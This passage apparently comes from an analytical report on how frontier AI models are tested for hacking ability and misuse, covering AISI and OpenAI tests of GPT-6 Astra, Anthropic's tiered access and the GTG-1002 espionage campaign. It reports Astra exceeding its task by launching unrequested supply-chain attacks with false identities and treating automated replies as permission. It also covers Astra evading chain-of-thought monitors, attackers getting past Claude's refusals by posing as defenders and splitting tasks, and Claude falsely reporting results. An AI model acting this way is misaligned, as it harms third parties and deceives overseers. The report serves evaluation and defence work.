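| Completed unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs (GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%) | Pre-release Astra in a simulation | Classifiers off |
| Solved AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run (GPT-5.6 Sol: never) | GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra | Off |

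None of these figures measures the public product with every filter on. That is reasonable for the Critical rating, which concerns what Astra could do for someone with full access. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the ExploitBench flaws, so it built a second set from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

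The refusal rate is harder to interpret. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without its production filters and chose prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Older models were bound to do badly on these prompts, so if the 91.5% comes from them, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerates the improvement. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

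### AISI's supply-chain test

In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other people install. An agent had tried this on the real internet during an earlier hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times. Across those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

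OpenAI later explained that AISI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking, to measure the model's underlying ability. AISI also switched off Astra's classifiers when it tested that model for similar behaviour before the public release, this time in a simulation with no internet connection. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, and the model then proposed attacking software outside the exercise. It wrote the malicious code, created false identities, made harmless contributions to build trust and posted comments supporting its own work until the reviewer approved it.

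Nobody had asked the models to carry out supply chain attacks, but Astra completed them in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

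The test is good evidence that Astra can carry out a long deception without help, and that its training doesn't reliably keep it within the limits of a task. Astra also completed more of these attacks than its predecessors under the same conditions. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, because a weaker model that tries the same attack will fail more often.

AISI measured the 29.2% with the classifiers off. To measure the rate for the public product, whose classifiers are meant to block this activity, it would have had to repeat the runs with them on. The figure also isn't a rate for ordinary work, because the agent was in a hacking exercise and could see a record of failed attempts. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain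 Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. For example, it might have attacked more freely because nobody could get hurt. But AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's honeypot tests ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's test. They used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and checked whether the model would attack nearby security systems instead of solving the task. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. AISI's result supports that warning, since both tests ran without active safeguards and differed mainly in the situation they gave the model.

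### A harder network in December

AISI published another test without safeguards on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agent had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

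A configuration error made the network easier to attack than AISI intended. The agents could reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login details. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI security team was responding to alerts. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. However, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI said the models' abilities probably exceed what it measured, and a better scaffold or a human guide might improve the results.

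OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about the ordinary product, but it applies less to trusted users, who have a separate tier so that they can use the model's hacking skills. For them, the tests without safeguards are a better guide, though OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever a customer uses it with tools.

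### How Anthropic assessed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic gives the two levels of access different names. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra filters for biology and hacking. Anthropic relaxes some of these filters for people and organisations it has vetted, and calls that version Mythos. At release, it offered Mythos through a verification programme for life sciences and promised to add it to its programme for security work soon.

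Fable's hacking filter works in two stages. First, a probe reads the model's internal activity during a conversation and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system decides whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead of Fable.

Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos with safeguards off. On Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns per attempt, the model got through an average of 11.8 of the 16 stages between reaching the flawed code and taking full control. In a second set of runs, the scaffold prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, which takes little effort and can elicit more from an agent. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking because it hadn't seen the model develop new attack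 methods. That tier and OpenAI's Critical level are defined differently, so comparing them doesn't show that Mythos is less capable than Astra.

Anthropic reports no hacking capability scores for Fable. All the capability tests consistently triggered Fable's filters, so Anthropic concluded that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 and gives attackers no extra help. The argument is sound for requests that trigger the filters. But Anthropic also lets all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities, and a stronger model might help an attacker with that search even if Opus 4.8 answers the later questions.

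In the biology tests, experts mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only version. One sentence in the card attributes all the results to the final version, but the detailed description contradicts it. Turning off Fable's filters wouldn't have been enough, since Mythos still has trained refusals. But the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed too, and Anthropic suspects that it was more prone to errors of scientific judgement than the final model. For two tests related to new biological weapons, Anthropic used the final Mythos.

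Some findings about one version also apply to the other. When Anthropic released the previous pair in June, it measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and expected similar behaviour from Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same. This reasoning works for behaviour that comes from the weights, but not for anything that depends on the filters or for requests that another model answers.

Anthropic also offers more limited access to Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. The product restricts what users can do with the model, so Anthropic relies less on vetting each of them.

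### The case for tiered access

Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so a single level of safeguards for all users will either hinder defenders if it is strict or help attackers if it is loose. Tiered access lets the developer give trusted defenders more access while limiting most users, and withdraw permission from anyone who misuses it.

Defenders can benefit from using these models. While testing Astra, the security company Irregular found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices and began reporting them to the people responsible for those products, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Strict filters can hinder defenders, too. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT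 users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

These examples don't show how many flaws trusted users have repaired, or whether they repair flaws faster than attackers find new ones. Small organisations may need the help most but be the least likely to qualify for it.

### Stolen accounts, mistaken vetting and failing filters

A developer grants permission to an account, so a thief who takes over a trusted account may also get its looser safeguards. There is little public evidence on how often this happens, and *Path to Astra* gives no figures, but two findings give indirect reason for concern. In OpenAI's simulation of programming work, one of Astra's flagged actions was to extract a service's login credential and use it to read Slack messages. Zero Energy shows that a model without safeguards can capture an administrator's credentials in a defended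 network. Companies with trusted access therefore have to protect their accounts from the same kind of attack they want the model to help them stop. The developer can limit the damage if it notices unusual activity in time and closes the account.

Vetting can fail even if nobody steals anything. The earlier OpenAI programme covered thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If a developer approved 5,000 people and misjudged one in 200, it would admit 25 people it should have rejected. An honest applicant may also have a dishonest colleague. The model might catch some of these cases by questioning suspicious requests, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, as Astra did in AISI's simulation when no user wanted an attack.

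Filters are the main protection against everyone else. AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Anthropic says that getting past Fable 5.1's safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, and that it has found no jailbreak of critical severity.

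Repeated attempts matter here, as they do in tests of hacking skill. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real figure could be much lower, because the model may refuse some requests however often the attacker rephrases them. The attacker also has to get past the classifiers, and repeated attempts may lead OpenAI to treat the account as higher-risk.

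One weakness of OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised actions is that it depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors in sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. The same monitoring covers the trusted users, who have the fewest other filters limiting their access to the model's hacking skills.

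## The tools used in a real espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. The case lets evaluators compare the attackers they imagine with a real one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days tracing the campaign and banning the accounts behind it.

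### A programming agent joined to ordinary tools

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to security software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to outside tools. Most of the software, such as network scanners and password crackers, was open source and familiar to professional testers. The code the attackers wrote themselves mainly connected these parts. Their framework split each attack into small tasks, assigned them to separate copies of Claude and kept a record of progress, so they could resume a campaign days later.

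Splitting the work also hid its purpose, because each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. This got them past the model's trained refusals for long enough to launch the campaign, though their sustained activity eventually exposed them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In its public announcement, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

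The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the number, speed and pattern of requests but doesn't show the calculation or say whether it includes the work of building the framework. In its two timed examples, the operator's work took only about 3 to 5% of the time. Neither figure shows how far Claude would have got alone, since a few minutes of human judgement may have kept an attack from failing.

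Claude also made false claims. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which made the operation less efficient. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the evidence

Some security researchers thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. According to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, security expert Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. He also expected existing defences to detect the open-source tools. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said that Anthropic had given no hint of how it identified the group. TechRadar's *Experts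 cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that other experts suspected Anthropic of playing down the human role.

Outsiders can't check the attribution without published evidence, which is a serious problem. The lack of evidence matters less for the description of the tools, because Anthropic could see in its own records what the attackers asked Claude to do. Beaumont's point about detection fits that description, since Anthropic also says the tools were ordinary.

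*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that critics also pointed to the low success rate. The agent succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets, which suggests that it was unreliable, but a few successes may be enough for a spy agency. An agent with a 5% chance of getting into each of 30 independent targets would have a 79% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰).

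The day after publication, Anthropic corrected one exaggeration in its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) included indicators of compromise for several newer cases. These indicators answer part of the complaint for those cases, but they don't help anyone check who was behind GTG-1002.

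### How the set-up compares with what evaluators test

Of the assets described earlier, specialist scaffolds such as Incalmo and Cochise are the most similar to GTG-1002's framework. They also divide an attack into tasks and track progress outside the model's context window. Meta tested Code World Model with a much simpler agent, which had two tools and no separate memory.

| Feature of the campaign | Tests that include something similar | What those tests miss |
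|---|---|---|
| Standard security tools | Cochise's starting machine had them installed | Meta's basic agent had to install any it wanted |
| Several copies of the model working on small tasks | Cochise passes tasks from a planner to an executor | Work on many organisations at the same time |
| Small tasks that hide the purpose | Capability tests avoid refusals by using helpful-only models or turning filters off | Whether the safeguards notice a harmful project made of harmless-looking requests |
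| A person who reviews findings and approves steps | Meta gave agents the correct result after a failed step on Hack The Box | A person's judgement during the attack |
| Real organisations with defenders | AISI's Zero Energy network had automated protection | People responding to alerts |

Some of these differences lead evaluators to underestimate the danger. An agent that gets stuck in a test usually fails, whereas GTG-1002's operators could redirect theirs in a few minutes. AISI acknowledged that a human guide might have improved Astra's results on Zero Energy. Evaluators could measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without a person who can help the agent for, say, ten minutes. That person's skill should match the threat scenario, because an expert would help the agent more than a novice would in the same time.

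Other differences make tests overstate a model's ability in real attacks. In a capture-the-flag task, software checks the hidden text an agent submits, so an agent that falsely claims success fails. In the real campaign, a false claim could waste the operators' time or send them after worthless data. A program can check whether a stolen password works, but judging whether a document is secret may take a person who knows the subject. The absence of defenders also inflates test results. Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo reached a target in 37 of 40 simulated networks, far more often than GTG-1002 succeeded against real organisations. The gap can't be attributed to defenders alone, because Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model GTG-1002 used, and the real networks probably differed in many other ways.

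The campaign also exposes a gap in safeguard tests. In Meta's test of the Muse Spark 1.1 API, testers sent harmful hacking requests and counted how many succeeded. A low count doesn't show what would happen if an attacker split one of those requests into ten that each looked like routine security work. To test for that, evaluators have to score the whole attack, including whether the developer's monitoring links the requests in time to stop it.

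GTG-1002 did not retrain Claude and could not have, because it had no access to the weights. An evaluation of the hosted model could therefore have left out malicious fine-tuning without missing anything in this case, but it would have missed a good deal if it had given the model only a command line and no memory.

### Attackers' scaffolds in 2026

By September 2026, the approach had spread well beyond one state-sponsored group. Anthropic described suspected spies, criminals and a political activist who had used Claude in this way between December 2025 and August 2026. Some wrote their own frameworks, and others downloaded public ones with much of the same scaffolding. The activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. In most of these operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic notes that an operation's autonomy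 does not determine how much harm it does, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

Some of these attackers had found ways to catch false claims. A Russian-speaking criminal's framework retested each finding and kept only those that gave working access. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, required its agents to supply evidence and tested their exploits on its own copies of the targeted products. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month.

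The group could reset those copies after every failure. Similarly, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had its agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware until they couldn't. Both groups could try as many times as they wanted and clearly tell when they had succeeded, all before approaching a real victim. An evaluator who allows only one attempt because the final target keeps a record would therefore underestimate how much such an attacker can prepare.

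In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked group using two public agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group combined one of the frameworks with a separate memory system that stored the agent's findings about its targets. Other attackers experimented with a plug-in for Claude Code containing lessons from more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities. Such a plug-in can give a hosted model specialist knowledge without retraining, and an evaluator could easily add a similar one to the asset.

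In November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source framework that attackers had used since at least August. The FBI said ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). This is evidence against using good scaffolds only when testing what expert attackers could do, because a novice can download one. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google found the public frameworks mainly exploit simple weaknesses and leave many traces.

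Google also found a framework that could attack without human approval. It compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it against organisations that hadn't yet installed the update. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) says the operator had connected the framework to leading commercial models and to locally run models, which were probably open-weight. A note on the server described the framework as a pilot. The server also held data stolen from victims, but it isn't clear from the available accounts how much of it the agents obtained by themselves.

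This framework combined different models, which most of the assessments described earlier don't test. Attackers had shown interest in this before. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to improve phishing software they wanted to run with DeepSeek. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in 2026 a China-linked espionage group used a program that let it choose between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex for different jobs.

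#### Stolen access and the attacker's budget

Evaluators usually assume that attackers pay for their own computing. Wei and colleagues gave their attackers a budget of less than $36, and the median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $429. Google still considers the cost of good models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers, but in several break-ins that its security company Mandiant investigated in 2026, attackers ran AI models on the victims' cloud accounts. Help Net Security reports that the charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst ones.

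Thieves often resell the access to many buyers, so we can't infer the cost of a single attack from those sums. Still, they show that a few hundred dollars isn't a safe upper limit on an attacker's budget. The activist in Anthropic's report ran his campaign for a month entirely on other people's API keys, which also made his requests look like theirs. Identity checks on new customers offer little protection against someone using an existing customer's key.

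Stolen keys don't give an attacker access to every model. The Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all of them failed.

### Misuse that developers can't see

A developer's report covers only the misuse of its own services that it detected and chose to disclose. Anthropic says it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude, so the group may have used other models for work that Claude refused or did badly. OpenAI likewise wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that attackers may use different models at different stages.

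The largest gap in these reports is misuse of open-weight models, because developers can't monitor the copies that attackers run privately. Suppose 50 groups misuse hosted models and another 50 run open-weight models privately. If developers catch a tenth of the groups using hosted models, they can report five cases, but none from the groups using open-weight models. The scarcity of retrained models in these reports is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't retrain models.

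Investigators who start from victims or attackers' servers can see some of what developers miss. Google found the framework that attacked without approval because its operator had left a server exposed. In May, Google found an exploit that it believed criminals had written with an AI model other than Gemini. The code contained signs of a model's work, such as long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Investigators can tell from such signs that an attacker used AI, but they may not be able to tell which model it was or whether the attacker had retrained it, and the signs disappear if the attacker cleans up the code.

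In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, while Anthropic described agents that tested and exploited production systems without supervision. Their accounts may differ because the companies can see different activity. They may also have meant different things by autonomy, since people still chose the targets in Anthropic's cases.

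The published cases are unrepresentative in other ways too. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity, so they probably look more sophisticated than ordinary misuse. The reports may also omit the most careful groups, who are harder to catch. Evaluators can reasonably conclude that a test should include a technique found in these reports, but they can't rule out a technique just because no report mentions it.

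Companies can fill some of the gaps by comparing what they know. In 2025, OpenAI confirmed that an attacker it had banned was one Anthropic had also reported, according to Axios. When people run open-weight models privately, there may be no second company with records to compare.

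## How a release assessment goes out of date

A careful assessment that was right when a model was released can be wrong a year later. The model's weights stay the same, but the software around them improves, rival models appear, and new experiments change what a test score implies. Many of the attackers in Anthropic's and Google's reports used frameworks, memory systems and plug-ins that other people had published. A developer that tested its model before such a tool existed couldn't have included it.

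### Measuring improvements in training compute

Researchers call a cheap improvement to a finished model a post-training enhancement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys these enhancements and sorts them into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

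A technique that helps with arithmetic and one that helps with web searches show up on different tests, so their effects are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each one into extra training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with an amount of compute C, and an enhancement raises its score to p. If the developer would have needed compute C′ to reach p without the enhancement, then

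compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the best. This pair beat a model with 175 billion parameters that answered in the ordinary way. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26. (175 divided by 6 is 29. The published figure fits a model of about 6.7 billion parameters, which the paper seems to have rounded down.)

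| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
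| An agent that explores several lines of action and learns from failures | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | The same |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who lack the money to train a leading model can still afford to improve one.

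The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the inventors of a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning is too high because the large model in the comparison was trained on too little text for its size. With another family of models, the estimates were much lower. The paper's figures for Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, are also inconsistent. Minerva's combined gain on general science tests is 30 in one passage but 6 and 12 in the detailed estimates. For one maths test the estimate is 1.2 million, which mainly shows that the method breaks down when extra training compute barely raises the score.

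### Whether gains multiply

Suppose a model would become dangerous if its developer had trained it with ten times as much compute. After the release, one group publishes a scaffold that improves the model as much as 4 times the training compute would, and another publishes a tool that improves it as much as 3 times would. Neither is enough alone, but if the gains multiply, using both is equivalent to 12 times the compute and would make the model dangerous.

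The gains from the scaffold and the tool may not multiply. If both fix the same mistakes, the combined gain might be little more than 4. For it to reach 10, the tool has to provide a gain of at least 2.5 to a model that already has the scaffold. Both gains also have to apply to the same task, since a gain of 4 in arithmetic and one of 3 in web searches can't be combined into a gain on a hacking test. But a tool might be useless until a scaffold lets the model operate it, in which case the combined gain would be larger than the product of the separate gains.

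Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gain from combining enhancements is usually well below the product of the separate gains, but they found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. One of their highest figures, a gain of more than 3,900 in how often people preferred a model's answers, can't be used to test this because they calculated it by multiplying separate gains of 30 and 130.

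AlphaCode, a programming system, offers a little direct evidence. Its developers added six enhancements one after another and raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. The score fell slightly after three of the six, though such small changes could be chance.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to extend the survey into a trend over time, as part of risk assessment work at SaferAI. They concluded that there wasn't enough data, and that how enhancements combine was one of the main open questions. The example with gains of 4 and 3 is therefore a warning about what could happen, and a developer can't use it to calculate when its own model will cross a threshold.

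### One set of hacking exercises, from 40% to 95%

Wei and colleagues tested their small-budget attacker on a set of school-level exercises that *InterCode* (2023) drew from the practice platform picoCTF. In the year and a half after *InterCode* introduced the set, the best published score on it more than doubled.

| Test | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2023 | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 |
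| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 (about 30%) |
| EnIGMA, a scaffold with special interactive tools, September 2024 | Not comparable with the others | 72 of 100 |
| Palisade Research, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 81 of 85 (95%) |

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes Palisade's agent, which was simple. The model wrote down its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through and used common, preinstalled hacking tools. It had up to 30 turns per attempt and five attempts per task.

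Part of the rise comes from how the testers counted. Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which needed web pages that no longer worked. If those count as failures, its score is 81%. EnIGMA's 72 successes would give it at most 85% on Palisade's smaller set, so the true gap between the two is probably closer to 10 points than to 23.

Palisade also ran different agents on the same models, which separates the effect of better elicitation from that of newer models. With a basic agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. With Palisade's final agent and five attempts, it solved 79, and using the newer o1-preview for planning added only two more. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from elicitation.

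Newer models made less difference. With the basic agent and one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, o1-preview solved 49, and GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4. Palisade didn't try its final agent with GPT-4 alone, so nobody knows how much of the 95% GPT-4 could have achieved when the 2023 paper came out. But GPT-4 solved 53 tasks when it just had ten attempts instead of one, so the first published score was too low even for the model tested.

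Some of the successes may have come from memory. An older model sometimes submitted answers that belonged to other tasks, and when Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to guess answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those were easy enough to guess in a turn or two. Even if all nine were memorised, the agent would still have solved 72 of the 85 tasks without relying on memory.

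### How much room a good test leaves

Gains as large as Palisade's partly reflect a poor starting point. The basic agent could take only ten actions, and it had access to only the last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. METR (2024) started from a better baseline, testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had stopped rising.

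OpenAI's training after the initial stage raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with METR's best agent. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions. The rate rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. The result covers only a few techniques and one family of models, and METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API. METR also kept only some kinds of task on which an agent had already had some success, which could have inflated the gains. But together with Palisade's result, it suggests that a developer can do a good deal to keep its assessment from going out of date by eliciting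 the model's capabilities thoroughly before release, which leaves fewer easy improvements for others to find.

In its guidelines, METR therefore asks testers to test for the capabilities that plausible later enhancement could bring out, not only those the model shows as it stands.

### Forecasts and results

A developer could plan better if it knew how fast scores would rise. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted the scores of leading agents in January 2026. They used two steps:

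rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It had risen roughly in a straight line over time. The function σ, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, turns the rating into a benchmark score. When Pimpale and colleagues tried the method on past data from other benchmarks, its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

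The low forecast was for a simple scaffold, and the high one included the best published scaffolds. The difference was already large at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the scores at the end of 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It was grading a separate survey of 421 people, but the figures can also be used to check the earlier forecasts.

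| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey's median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking tasks | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench: AI research engineering, where 1 is the experts' level | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

These results are the best that anyone published, so the fair comparison is with the high forecasts. The high forecast was a little too high for software problems and 16 points too low for hacking. Agents also passed the experts' level on RE-Bench about a year before the date that Pimpale and colleagues thought most likely, though that result covers five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for models using increasing amounts of computing power when answering.

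Other forecasts missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Recent forecasts of hacking ability have mostly been too low. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long they take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

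These forecasts concern the best agents available at the time, so they combine gains from new models with gains from better use of old ones. They help a developer guess what rivals will offer next year, but not how much stronger its own released model will become.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

Since nobody can predict the gains precisely, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers leave a safety margin by treating a test score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability and acting before the score reaches the dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

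That margin is smaller than it looks if an attacker can start again after failing. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Much of Anthropic's margin therefore covered simple repetition, which was already possible on the day of the test, leaving less for scaffolds that people hadn't yet invented.

Repeating the tests on a schedule reduces the margin a developer needs, because the margin has to last only until the next test. If capability doubles every T months, a margin of a factor M lasts

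T × log₂ M

months. With AISI's first estimate for hacking, a fourfold margin would last 16 months. With the revised estimate, it would last a little over nine. A developer that had planned a test every year on the basis of the first figure would have been too late. (AISI's trend includes new models, so this applies to a developer planning for its next models. A single model with fixed weights should improve more slowly.)

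METR used a time limit of this kind when it reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR calculated that this task length could reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 if OpenAI's models improved at the fastest rate consistent with past data. METR considered even 20 hours too short for a model to take over AI research or survive independently on the internet, so it rated those risks low for six months.

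The limit on that conclusion is useful because readers know when to stop relying on it. But METR assumed that no breakthrough would interrupt the trend, and it had been making such projections for only about eight months. The conclusion also depended on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve the model drastically.

A schedule also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the developer noticing a change. Meta promises a new report when it adds tools that materially increase dangerous capabilities. A developer will know when it has added such tools, but it may not notice when someone outside the company publishes a better scaffold.

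### Open models catch up

An assessment that relies on marginal risk also goes out of date as other models appear. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the test and the date.

| Estimate | Subject | Open models trail by |
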